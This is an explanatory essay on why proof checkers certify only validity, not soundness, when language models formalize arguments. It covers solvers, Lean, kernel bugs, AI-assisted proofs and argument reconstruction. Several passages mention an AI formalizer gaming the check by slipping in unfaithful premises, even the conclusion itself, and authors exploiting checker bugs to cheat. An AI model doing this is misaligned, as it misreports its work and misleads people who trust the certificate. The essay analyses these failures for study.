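# Valid but unsound and question-begging formalizations of AI-written arguments

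## What a proof checker certifies when it is given an argument

Formalization translates an argument from ordinary language into formulas of a formal logic. A program can then test whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the subject. Language models can now write the argument, the translation, and the proof that the program checks. An argument that passes the test is valid, but it may still have a false premise, which makes it unsound, or rest on a premise that nobody would accept without first accepting the conclusion, which makes it question-begging. A proof checker passes arguments of both kinds because it tests only validity.

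### Validity and soundness

An argument consists of sentences, one of which is the conclusion; the others are the premises. Logicians use interpretations to define what it means for the conclusion to follow from the premises. An interpretation gives meaning to the names and predicates in a formula, where predicates are symbols that stand for properties, such as being a tiger. In the standard treatment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out, an interpretation consists of a non-empty collection of objects, called the domain, and an assignment. The assignment gives each name an object from the domain and each one-place predicate the set of objects that it holds of. Every sentence is then true or false under that interpretation. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes all its premises true. It is *sound*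 if it is valid and all its premises are true in the actual world, with the words taken as the author meant them.

This argument is valid and sound:

> Every tiger is a mammal, and every mammal is a vertebrate.  
> So every tiger is a vertebrate.

Put fish in place of mammals and the argument stays valid but becomes unsound, since tigers are not fish:

> Every tiger is a fish, and every fish is a vertebrate.  
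> So every tiger is a vertebrate.

The conclusion has not changed and is still true. Showing that an argument is unsound removes one reason for believing its conclusion and does nothing to refute it. The next argument is invalid, although every sentence in it is true:

> Every tiger is a vertebrate, and every mammal is a vertebrate.  
> So every tiger is a mammal.

If "tiger" meant trout, both premises would still be true but the conclusion would become false. One such interpretation is enough to show that an argument is invalid.

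Anyone can judge validity in cases like these by looking at words such as "every" and "so". Judging soundness takes knowledge of the subject, and even reference works make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this as an example of a sound argument: all tigers are mammals, and no mammals have scales, so no tigers have scales. The argument is valid, but its second premise is false because pangolins are mammals and have scales. The argument is therefore unsound, which checking its form alone would not reveal.

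### From prose to verdict

Suppose somebody asks a language model what to do about an old road bridge, and the model writes: "Heavy lorries damage the bridge, and traffic that damages it has no business being there. The council should bar them." The first step toward a formal check is to extract the premises and the conclusion, which the same model or another one can do:

> Every heavy lorry damages the bridge, and whatever damages the bridge should be barred.  
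> So every heavy lorry should be barred.

Extracting a premise already requires a person or program to choose how to read the prose. Here, "heavy lorries" became "every heavy lorry" and "traffic" became "whatever". Both readings are reasonable.

Next, each sentence becomes a formula. Let H(x) stand for "x is a heavy lorry", D(x) for "x damages the bridge" and B(x) for "x should be barred". These ordinary-language readings are glosses: they help human readers, and the checker makes no use of them. With ∀x for "for every x" and → for "if … then", the argument is:

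> Premise 1: ∀x (H(x) → D(x))  
> Premise 2: ∀x (D(x) → B(x))  
> Conclusion: ∀x (H(x) → B(x))

One way to test it is with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes these solvers as typically combining a component that handles the "and", "or" and "not" structure of the formulas with one that handles a particular theory, such as arithmetic on real numbers. The bridge argument needs only the first component. The second would matter if the argument defined "heavy" as "over 40 tonnes".

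A solver looks for an interpretation that makes formulas true, whereas validity is a claim about all interpretations. The way round this is to negate the conclusion. An argument is valid exactly when no interpretation makes its premises and the negation of its conclusion true together, so the solver receives the premises plus the negated conclusion and searches for such an interpretation. For the bridge argument the search is short enough to do by hand:

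1. The negated conclusion amounts to the claim that at least one heavy lorry should not be barred. Call it c. Then H(c) is true and B(c) is false.
2. Premise 1 holds of everything, so it holds of c: if H(c), then D(c). Since H(c) is true, D(c) is true.
3. Premise 2 also holds of c: if D(c), then B(c). So B(c) is true.
4. Step 1 made B(c) false. No interpretation can place c both inside and outside the set of things that should be barred.

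The three formulas cannot all be true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which shows that the argument is valid. Without premise 2, the solver returns "satisfiable". In a domain with one object, where H and D hold of that object and B holds of nothing, premise 1 is true and the conclusion is false. The solver can output this interpretation as a counterexample.

Working systems follow the same plan. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on judging syllogisms, arguments with two premises and three terms like the ones above. A language model extracts the terms, premises and conclusion and labels each sentence by type ("all", "no", "some", "some not"). The system encodes the result in first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some" that the bridge formulas use, and passes it to Z3, a widely used SMT solver. The system checks whether the premises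 are consistent before it tests validity, because contradictory premises entail everything. *ATA* (2025) applies the negation trick to insurance. To establish that a customer called Alice is covered, its solver shows that the terms of the policy cannot be true together with "Alice is not covered". *ATA* also uses the solver to list which formulas sufficed for the result. For the bridge argument, that list would contain both premises.

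A solver does not always reach an answer. Satisfiability in first-order logic is undecidable, which means no program can return a correct verdict on every set of formulas. FregeLogic stops Z3 after five seconds and records the result as undefined.

The other way to test the argument is to write a proof and hand it to a proof checker, a program that accepts a derivation only if every step follows the rules of the logic. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write machine-checkable proofs, contains one. In Lean the bridge argument with its proof looks like this:

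```
example {V : Type} (H D B : V → Prop)
    (p1 : ∀ x, H x → D x)
    (p2 : ∀ x, D x → B x) :
    ∀ x, H x → B x :=
  fun x h => p2 x (p1 x h)
```

The last line is the whole proof. Given any x and a proof h that x is a heavy lorry, applying premise p1 to h gives a proof that x damages the bridge, and applying p2 to that result gives a proof that x should be barred.

In first-order logic the two methods agree on which arguments are valid, because a conclusion is true in every interpretation that satisfies the premises exactly when it can be derived from them in finitely many steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) relies on this equivalence to check the reasoning of language models with automated provers. A counterexample from a solver shows that the argument is invalid, but a failed attempt at a Lean proof may show only that the model did not find a proof. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*,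 Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had models translate English premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, and then try to prove the theorem or its negation. The answer was "True" if the model proved the theorem, "False" if it proved the negation, and "Uncertain" otherwise.

### Three ways a certified argument can fail

A proof checker certifies that the formal argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from the listed premises. To believe the original conclusion on this basis, a reader has to assume that the checker works, that the formulas mean the same as the original sentences, and that there is good reason to believe the premises. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the other two are right.

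Checkers do have bugs, and in July 2026 one of them led to an apparent refutation of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the error in a postmortem, which is excerpted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug was in Lean's kernel, the small core of the program that checks proofs. For one kind of nested definition, the kernel generated and checked an auxiliary definition that left out some components of the original. An ill-formed expression in one of those components went unchecked, and it could be used to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", the statement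 that is never true. Everything follows from "False", so the bug could have "proved" any theorem, according to the July 28 release notes of Lean (2026). Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a few lines and reported it that day, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

The usual defence against such bugs is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The Collatz file got past this defence too, because a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, had an unrelated bug. The file put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that Lean skipped. The August 21 notes of Lean (2026) list further kernel faults that allowed a proof of "False". An OpenAI researcher found one of them with the company's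 internal models, and nanoda had accepted the bogus proof that exploited another. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the Collatz affair, notes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants.

Logicians and programmers call these "soundness bugs", but "soundness" here means something different from what it means for an argument. A *sound proof system* derives a conclusion from premises only if the argument from those premises to that conclusion is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that the system it presents is sound in this sense. A soundness bug makes the program accept a derivation that a sound system would not contain, so the program wrongly reports that the argument is valid. De Moura called the July fault "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", meaning that the rules were correct but the code failed to enforce them.

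Lean can accept an unsound argument without malfunctioning. If heavy lorries do not damage the bridge, premise 1 is false and the bridge argument is unsound, but Lean is right to accept it because the conclusion still follows. The Collatz file, by contrast, exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a regression test built from the exploit, describes it as yielding a proof of "False" that uses no axioms, so there was no false premise to find. The current kernel rejects that test file, which an older release accepts, but no future release will reject the bridge argument for having a false premise.

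Checker bugs are a minor concern for short arguments about everyday matters. Only code that sends a specially built definition straight to the kernel could trigger the July bug, and a reader can check the bridge argument by hand. Bugs matter more when a proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long and its author, human or machine, has an incentive to cheat.

Translation is a larger risk. Kim and colleagues distinguish valid proofs from faithful formalizations. A proof is valid if Lean's kernel accepts it, and a formalization is faithful if its axioms preserve the meaning of the original premises. Either can hold without the other. A dispute of this sort arose in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof passes Lean, and de Moura told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução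 na matemática* that members of the community had also run it through checkers they built. Mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question. More checkers cannot settle that question because they all start from the same formal statement.

Arguments in ordinary prose, such as the one about lorries and the bridge, are more vulnerable to formalization errors than mathematics is. A mathematician who uses Lean can draw on a library of agreed definitions. No such library constrains a model that formalizes ordinary prose, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, invents its predicates and axioms as it goes. Some of the resulting errors block the proof, so they don't get a bad argument certified. If premise 1 were reversed to say "whatever damages the bridge is a heavy lorry", the conclusion would no longer follow and the solver would return a counterexample. Other errors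 let a proof succeed when it should fail. Suppose the original text had said that *some* of what damages the bridge should be barred. That does not support barring every heavy lorry, so a faithful formalization would fail. If the model wrote "whatever" instead of "some", the check would succeed, but it would rely on a premise that the author neither stated nor defended. A model can also insert an entirely new premise, even the conclusion itself.

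In the remaining case, the checker works and the formulas are faithful, but the premises do not support the conclusion. Premise 1 may be false, because an engineer's survey shows that the bridge carries heavy lorries without harm. It may be a guess, because there is no survey. Or someone may accept premise 2 only because they have already decided that heavy lorries should go, so the argument gives them no new reason. The checker issues the same certificate each time, and the certificate is correct. This report is about arguments whose premises fail in these ways. It also covers unfaithful translation when the translation adds a false, unsupported or question-begging premise that the original argument did not contain.

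## Why a validity check cannot tell whether the premises are true

No improvement to solvers or proof checkers would make them catch a false premise about lorries. A short argument shows why:

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true under every interpretation of its symbols that makes all its premises true. Whether the premises are in fact true depends on the interpretation its author intended, which a validity checker doesn't receive. The checker therefore gives the same verdict on two arguments that consist of the same formulas, even if one has true premises and the other has false ones.

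The opening claim follows from the definitions of validity and truth. The claim about what a checker receives is less obvious, because formalizations often contain English words whose meanings seem to be included.

### The bridge argument with goldfish in it

Keep the three formulas of the bridge argument and change the glosses. Let H(x) stand for "x is a goldfish", D(x) for "x has composed an opera" and B(x) for "x should be archbishop":

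> Every goldfish has composed an opera, and whatever has composed an opera should be archbishop.  
> So every goldfish should be archbishop.

A solver that tests the goldfish argument runs the same search as before and again returns "unsatisfiable", so this argument has the same certificate as the bridge argument.

Writing `HeavyLorry` in place of `H` in the Lean version of the bridge argument makes no difference. The fragment `(H D B : V → Prop)` introduces H, D and B as variables, so the theorem covers any three predicates over any collection of objects. Lean's kernel also tracks these variables by position and ignores their names, so it treats a version with `Goldfish` and a version with `HeavyLorry` as the same theorem.

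A program that takes only the formulas cannot reliably report whether premise 1 is true. If heavy lorries do damage the bridge, the program should answer "true" when H and D are about lorries and damage, and "false" when they are about goldfish and operas. But its input is the same in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

A solver can tell whether some premises are true, though this helps little with an argument about a bridge. It can recognize a premise that is true under every interpretation, such as "every heavy lorry is a heavy lorry", or false under every interpretation. A solver with built-in arithmetic also keeps the meanings of the numerals and "less than" fixed, so it can reject the premise that 44 is less than 40. It still cannot determine whether a particular lorry weighs 44 tonnes.

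A language model that read the predicate names would probably flag the goldfish example. That would be useful, but it would depend entirely on the model's reading of English, not on the proof check, and would be only as reliable as the model is on such questions.

### Every certificate certifies a conditional

The *deduction theorem* makes the limit precise. For premises P₁ to Pₙ and a conclusion C that are all complete sentences, C is derivable from the premises exactly when the single sentence "if P₁ and … and Pₙ, then C" is derivable from no premises.

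An "if … then" sentence of first-order logic is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. If an argument is valid, no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion C false. So no interpretation makes the conditional "if all the premises are true, then C" false, which means that it is a logical truth and has a proof. Conversely, anyone who has proved the conditional and accepts the premises can derive C in one step.

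In Lean the theorem amounts to moving the premises across a colon:

```
example {V : Type} (H D B : V → Prop) :
    (∀ x, H x → D x) → (∀ x, D x → B x) →
      ∀ x, H x → B x :=
  fun p1 p2 x h => p2 x (p1 x h)
```

This version has no premises, only a longer conclusion, and Lean's kernel treats it as the same theorem as the original. Lean therefore certifies that *if* every heavy lorry damages the bridge and whatever damages the bridge should be barred, *then* every heavy lorry should be barred. An engineer who has measured the bridge and found no damage can accept this conditional, and so can a councillor who thinks deliveries justify some damage.

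The two premises and the conclusion can each be true or false, which makes eight combinations. The certificate rules out only the combination in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Each of the other seven holds under some interpretation, including the one in which all three sentences are false and the one in which both premises are false but the conclusion is true.

### Certificates for C and for not-C

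Since a certificate says so little about the conclusion itself, it is not hard to get one for any conclusion at all. For any sentence C, take any other sentence A. The premises "A" and "if A, then C" entail C. To get a certificate for the opposite view, use "A" and "if A, then not C". If A is "seven is a prime number", the arguments run:

> Seven is a prime number. If seven is a prime number, the council should bar heavy lorries.  
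> So the council should bar heavy lorries.

> Seven is a prime number. If seven is a prime number, the council should not bar heavy lorries.  
> So the council should not bar heavy lorries.

Both arguments are valid, but at most one is sound, because their conclusions cannot both be true. Seven is prime, so the false premise must be one of the two conditionals. Since A is true, "if A, then C" is true exactly when C is, so the conditional is as doubtful as the original claim about the lorries.

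Two valid arguments can have plausible premises and contradictory conclusions. One side argues that heavy lorries damage the bridge and that, if they do, the council should bar them. The other argues that the cement works depends on heavy lorries and that, if it does, the council should not bar them. If the lorries do damage the bridge and the cement works does depend on them, at least one of the conditionals is false, and the dispute is over which. The checker certifies both arguments as valid, so an advocate can mislead the council by showing it only one of them with its correct certificate.

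Learning only that someone has a certificate for C should not change anyone's opinion of C, because a certificate was available whether C was true or false. Readers might change their opinion if they find that they already believe the premises, or have good reason to, but they have to look at the premises to find this out.

A reader who looks at the premises and still rejects the conclusion can put the same certificate to a different use. Suppose a councillor is convinced that heavy lorries damage the bridge, but also that the council should not bar all of them, because some bring oxygen to the hospital. The certificate shows her that she must give up the principle that whatever damages the bridge should be barred. She can have that inference certified too:

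```
example {V : Type} (H D B : V → Prop)
    (p1 : ∀ x, H x → D x)
    (nc : ¬ ∀ x, H x → B x) :
    ¬ ∀ x, D x → B x :=
  fun p2 => nc (fun x h => p2 x (p1 x h))
```

Here ¬ means "not". The expression in the inner brackets is the original proof, unchanged. The bridge argument uses it to get from the premises to the conclusion, while the councillor uses it to get from the denial of the conclusion to the denial of a premise. Philosophers say that one person's *modus ponens* is another's *modus tollens*, after the Latin names for arguing forwards and backwards along a conditional. Which direction is reasonable depends on whether the premises are more credible than the denial of the conclusion, and the proof does not include that comparison.

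### How doubts about the premises add up

People usually regard a premise as probable rather than simply true or false, and several probable premises can leave the conclusion of a valid argument quite doubtful.

Suppose an argument has ten premises and each is 95% probable. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. Each premise has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one of them is false cannot exceed the sum of these chances, which is 10 × 5% = 50%. So the conclusion is at least 50% probable, and validity guarantees no more than that. In general the guaranteed minimum is

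> 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)],

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the premises, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The philosopher Ernest Adams, who developed a logic for uncertain premises, called each term 1 − p the *uncertainty* of a premise.

If ten premises each have a 95% chance of being true, the conclusion of a valid argument from them can be as little as 50% likely. This happens when no two premises are false together and the conclusion is false whenever a premise is. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the conclusion is at least that likely. If they are either all true or all false, for instance because they come from the same survey, the conclusion is at least 95% likely.

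| Number of premises, each 95% probable | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion | Minimum if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

Ten equally probable premises guarantee that a valid argument's conclusion is at least 95% probable only if each premise is at least 99.5% probable, and few claims about bridges or councils are that probable.

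These figures are minimums, because the conclusion may have other support that makes it more probable than this argument alone can show. Rewriting three sentences of prose as ten premises makes the existing doubts about an argument easier to see, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. A certificate removes the doubt about whether the conclusion follows, but the premises remain as uncertain as they were, and a proof checker has no place to enter that uncertainty.

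### Argumentation frameworks have the same limit

Proof checkers accept premises without testing them. Some other formal systems allow arguments to conflict and then determine which ones survive, so we might hope that they would reject false premises.

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the best-known system of this kind in 1995. A Dung *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which. It amounts to a graph in which each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow. Dung defined several ways to select acceptable arguments from such a graph. The most cautious selection is the *grounded extension*, and a simple procedure finds it in any finite graph:

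1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all among the rejected ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The accepted arguments are the grounded extension.

Here is an example with three arguments:

> *Ban:* Heavy lorries damage the bridge, so the council should ban them.  
> *Survey:* An engineer's survey found that heavy lorries do not damage the bridge.  
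> *Absence:* The engineer never visited the bridge, so her survey is worthless.

*Survey* attacks *Ban*, and *Absence* attacks *Survey*. Nothing attacks *Absence*, so the procedure accepts it and then rejects *Survey*. *Survey* was the only attacker of *Ban*, so the procedure accepts *Ban* too. The grounded extension contains *Absence* and *Ban*.

But suppose that *Absence* is false and the engineer spent four days at the bridge. Nobody has entered an objection, so the graph is the same, and the procedure still accepts *Absence* and the recommendation that depends on it. If someone adds a fourth argument, *Log*, which attacks *Absence* by citing four days of visits in the site log, the procedure accepts *Log*, rejects *Absence*, accepts *Survey* and rejects *Ban*. The facts about the engineer are the same in both runs, and the recommendation changes because someone who knew about the log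 added it.

The renaming argument applies here too, perhaps more plainly. A proof checker works with the internal structure of each sentence, whereas Dung's procedure works only with which arguments attack which. Any three arguments in which the first attacks the second and the second attacks the third have the same grounded extension, whatever they are about.

ASPIC+, a later framework that Henry Prakken, Sanjay Modgil and others developed, restores the structure by building arguments from premises and rules that lead from premises to conclusions. It divides the premises into axioms, which no argument can attack, and ordinary premises, which an argument attacks if its conclusion contradicts them. If "heavy lorries damage the bridge" is an ordinary premise, an opponent can attack it by adding the survey result as a premise, along with a rule that leads from a clean survey to the conclusion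 that lorries do not damage the bridge.

This is an advantage over a proof checker, because ASPIC+ can represent the objection, but the user still has to supply it. If the survey isn't in the system, the claim about damage stands unopposed whether it is true or false. The user also decides which premises count as axioms, and making the claim about damage an axiom puts it beyond attack. Many versions of the framework also use a ranking of premises by strength, again supplied by the user, and an attack on a premise fails if the premise outranks it.

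### Why formal proof works in mathematics

Mathematicians seem to be a counterexample to this. When a proof checker accepts a proof of an important theorem, they usually come to believe the theorem itself, not just that it follows from the premises.

In the most prominent case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function other than the negative even integers have real part ½. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released some 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times notes is more than any human could digest, and published no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence"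 that the proof is correct.

The deduction theorem applies to this proof as much as to the bridge argument. Lean certified that the Riemann Hypothesis follows from certain axioms. The two arguments differ in which axioms they use and who chose them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal. Another is a version of the axiom of choice, which allows a proof to pick an object from any collection known to be non-empty. The third governs the construction in which mathematicians treat related objects as the same, as they do with ½ and 2/4.

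Lean's users had relied on these axioms for years to prove theorems unrelated to the zeta function, and nobody adopted them in order to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. A mathematician who doubted the hypothesis could in principle take the councillor's way out and reject the axiom of choice, but would then also have to give up a great deal of accepted mathematics.

A clean list of axioms is not enough, however. If you name the bridge argument and have Lean list the axioms it depends on, the list is empty, and so shorter than the one for the Riemann Hypothesis. The premises about damage and barring do not appear on it because they are part of the theorem's statement. A mathematician could hide an unproved assumption in the same way, by proving "if this estimate holds, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true" and announcing only the conclusion. Such conditionals are fine if their authors label them.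 *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, reports separate machine checks of the closing steps of Alpöge's proof, with the hard estimate as an explicit hypothesis. The complete proof also proves the estimate.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which in this case is short. It asserts that the real part of s is ½ for every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, excluding the negative even integers and the point s = 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics. It has no other conditions. Alpöge did not write the statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that produced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, well over a year before there was a proof. According to the Lean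 community, two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly the one in Mathlib.

The definitions behind a statement need checking too. In *MENTA v6*, posted on a Lean forum in May 2025, González (2025) announced that he had formalized an equivalence with the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. One reply quoted a comment from his code that calls the zeta function a "stub", a programming term for a stand-in. Although no proof was marked as missing, the theorem was about this stand-in rather than the zeta function itself.

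Reading the definitions can be a large job. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who meet such claims, describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

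Xena also shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a version for Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake shows up when the proof fails. A validity check gives no such warning about a false premise, because premises need no proof.

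By early December 2026 the checks of the Riemann Hypothesis proof had turned up no serious error. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version that is only about 76,000 lines long in its most compact form. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six proof-checking kernels had accepted it by the next day. Human understanding lags behind the formal checking. Rubinstein's own draft explanation, 265 pages long in its 22 November version, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so its conclusion is still conditional. On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page note that, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), sets out the core of the argument in readable form. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted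 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its million-dollar prize for a solution. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

None of these open questions is about a doubtful premise. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, names two assumptions that would remain even if every check passed: that the kernels are correct, and that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. The bridge argument also needs credible premises. Maier can reasonably leave that requirement out because his readers already accept the axioms.

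The question of whether the premises are true comes back when a mathematician adds their own axioms. On 29 November the company Axiom Math extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) relies on three results from the literature, which its Lean code adds as axioms. The code therefore checks only the deduction from those results to the new theorems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an independent check, published a day later, which confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those three extra axioms. Someone still had to establish that the axioms match the published theorems. This takes expert work, but the task is well defined because the experts have three formal sentences to compare with three papers. Anyone who doubts the papers can examine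 their proofs, and in time somebody may formalize those proofs and remove the extra axioms.

An argument in ordinary prose differs on each of these points. The person or model arguing for the conclusion also writes the axioms, often in the same sitting. No library of other results depends on "whatever damages the bridge should be barred", so an author can adopt it for one argument and drop it for the next, and a reader can reject it without giving up anything else. Nobody can derive the premise about damage from axioms that everyone shares, because no such axioms mention the bridge. Deriving it from other claims, about axle loads and the strength of old masonry, would only replace one premise with several, and at some point somebody would still have to inspect the bridge.

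## False and unsupported premises in valid reconstructions

The premise that heavy lorries damage the bridge may be false, as an inspection might show. It may also be unsupported because nobody has inspected the bridge, or the bridge may have been inspected without the council ever hearing about it. These faults need different remedies. A language model that rebuilds an argument in logic can introduce any of them when it adds premises the author left unstated.

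### False, unsupported and unshared premises

Premise 1 of the bridge argument is the claim that every heavy lorry damages the bridge. It can fail in at least three ways:

The premise that every heavy lorry damages the arches is *false* if strain gauges show that heavy lorries do no damage. It is *unsupported* if nobody has measured anything and the author saw cracks and guessed that lorries had caused them. It is *unshared* if gauges show that every heavy lorry does damage, but the readings are in a contractor's files and the council has only an anonymous letter.

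A false premise makes the argument unsound. An unsupported premise may be true, so the argument may be sound, but nobody has reason to think so. An unshared premise is one that the audience has no reason to accept, even if the author has excellent reasons. The contractor can fix that by publishing the readings. An unsupported premise needs measurements, which may refute it. The author has to replace a false premise, perhaps with a weaker one about lorries over 40 tonnes, and may then have to weaken the conclusion too.

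A premise can also be well supported but false. If the gauges are faulty, premise 1 may be false although everyone has good reason to believe it.

Readers are more likely to disagree with premise 2, that whatever damages the bridge should be barred, than to refute it with a measurement. A haulier who thinks deliveries justify some wear will reject it whatever the gauges show, so the author would have to argue for it from something the haulier already accepts. In the extreme case, people accept a premise only because they already accept the conclusion, so the argument begs the question.

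### How to make any argument valid

People rarely write down all their premises. The argument "heavy lorries damage the bridge, so the council should bar them" has only one stated premise, and a solver would return a counterexample. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Unstated premises appear even in logic exercises. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) identifies a problem in the FOLIO dataset whose formulas state that Lily is a customer, which the English version never mentions.

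A formalizer that has to produce a valid argument can always do so. Given premises P₁ to Pₙ and a conclusion C, it adds one more premise:

> If P₁ and … and Pₙ, then C.

In the lorry example, the added conditional is "if heavy lorries damage the bridge, the council should bar them". The same method produced a valid argument from "seven is a prime number" to a ban on heavy lorries. The added conditional is an *empty repair* because it restates the step from premises to conclusion as a premise without giving a reason to accept it. Anyone who doubted the step will doubt the new premise just as much.

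The empty repair, which adds the premise "if P₁ and … and Pₙ, then C", is the weakest repair possible. If some other premise B, together with P₁ to Pₙ, entails C, then by the deduction theorem B alone entails that conditional. So anyone who accepts a successful repair must accept the empty one too. The empty repair attributes no more to the author than any other successful repair would, but it leaves critics very little to test.

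"Whatever damages the bridge should be barred" is a more informative *bridging premise*. It applies to more than lorries, so a critic can test it on other cases. Road salt also damages the bridge, but the council would not bar salt in an icy January. The author might narrow the premise to "whatever damages the bridge and has another route should be barred", which no longer covers salt. The argument then needs the further premise that heavy lorries have another route, which can be checked on a map. The more informative premise is more likely to be false, but it helps the council see what the argument depends on.

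Adding an empty premise is the standard way to make an argument valid when it was never meant to be deductive. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work in informal logic and add "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." Their template for a generalization lists the evidence and adds that if the evidence holds, the generalization is true. Their template for an inference to the best explanation adds that if the observations hold and the hypothesis explains them, the hypothesis is true.

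Suppose the cracks widened in each of twelve weeks with heavy lorries and in none of twelve weeks without them. This is good evidence that heavy lorries damage the bridge, but not proof, since the lorry-free weeks may also have been warmer. The template produces a valid argument whose last premise is "if the cracks behaved in this way, heavy lorries damage the bridge". The doubt about the weather now applies to that premise instead of the inference. Readers can still account for the doubt by giving the premise a probability, say 90%, but they may overlook the one premise that nobody measured because the argument is valid and the readings are well documented.

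### Charity and distortion

Many repairs would make an argument valid, so a formalizer needs grounds other than validity for choosing one. A *charitable* repair takes the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous text. A *faithful* repair adds only what the author was relying on. A repair *distorts* the argument if it commits the author to something they did not mean or quietly removes a mistake they made.

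*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a study of reviews of machine-learning papers, gives an example of distortion. A reviewer had written that the researchers could have tried a cheaper method and that the trade-off between cost and performance would be interesting to see. A language model rebuilt this as an argument that they *should* have tried it, adding the premise that if the researchers could have done something interesting, they should have done it. The resulting argument was valid, but it attributed an absurd principle to the reviewer, and refuting that principle would not refute the original remark. The study's full system, which checks for faithfulness, produced a reconstruction with the milder conclusion that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate.

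Ryu, Chu and colleagues split faithfulness into three requirements. A reconstruction must be accurate, include every essential premise, and leave out unnecessary ones. Much of the accuracy check concerns bridging premises that are too general. In one example, the original argument is that we allow contraception, abortion likewise prevents the development of a potential human being, and so we should allow abortion. The model's first reconstruction used general premises: anything that prevents such development has the morally relevant property, and if we allow one thing with that property, we should allow any other. A second model call, acting as judge, rejected these premises because they would also cover abstinence, which the author did not have in mind. The next attempt mentioned only contraception and abortion, and the judge accepted it.

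The judge may have read the author correctly, but the change also made the argument harder to criticize. The general premises have an obvious counterexample in forced sterilization, which also prevents potential human beings from developing but which few people who allow contraception would allow. The replacement is a conditional about two named practices, so a critic can only dispute it by disputing the original inference directly, which makes the repair nearly empty. Preferring narrow bridging premises avoids attributing principles to authors who never held them, but it can also let authors argue without a general principle.

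When the original argument is bad, making a reconstruction more charitable can make it less faithful. The judge inside this system is instructed to be charitable, but the researchers instructed the judge comparing finished reconstructions not to reward one for fixing or improving the author's logic. The system also handles formal fallacies, which are errors of logical form, separately. One text argued that if there were no moral absolutes, cultures would disagree about morality, and since they do disagree, there are no moral absolutes. The conclusion does not follow, and the system left the reconstruction invalid. Without the separate handling, reconstructions of fallacious arguments won only 26% of comparisons, excluding ties.

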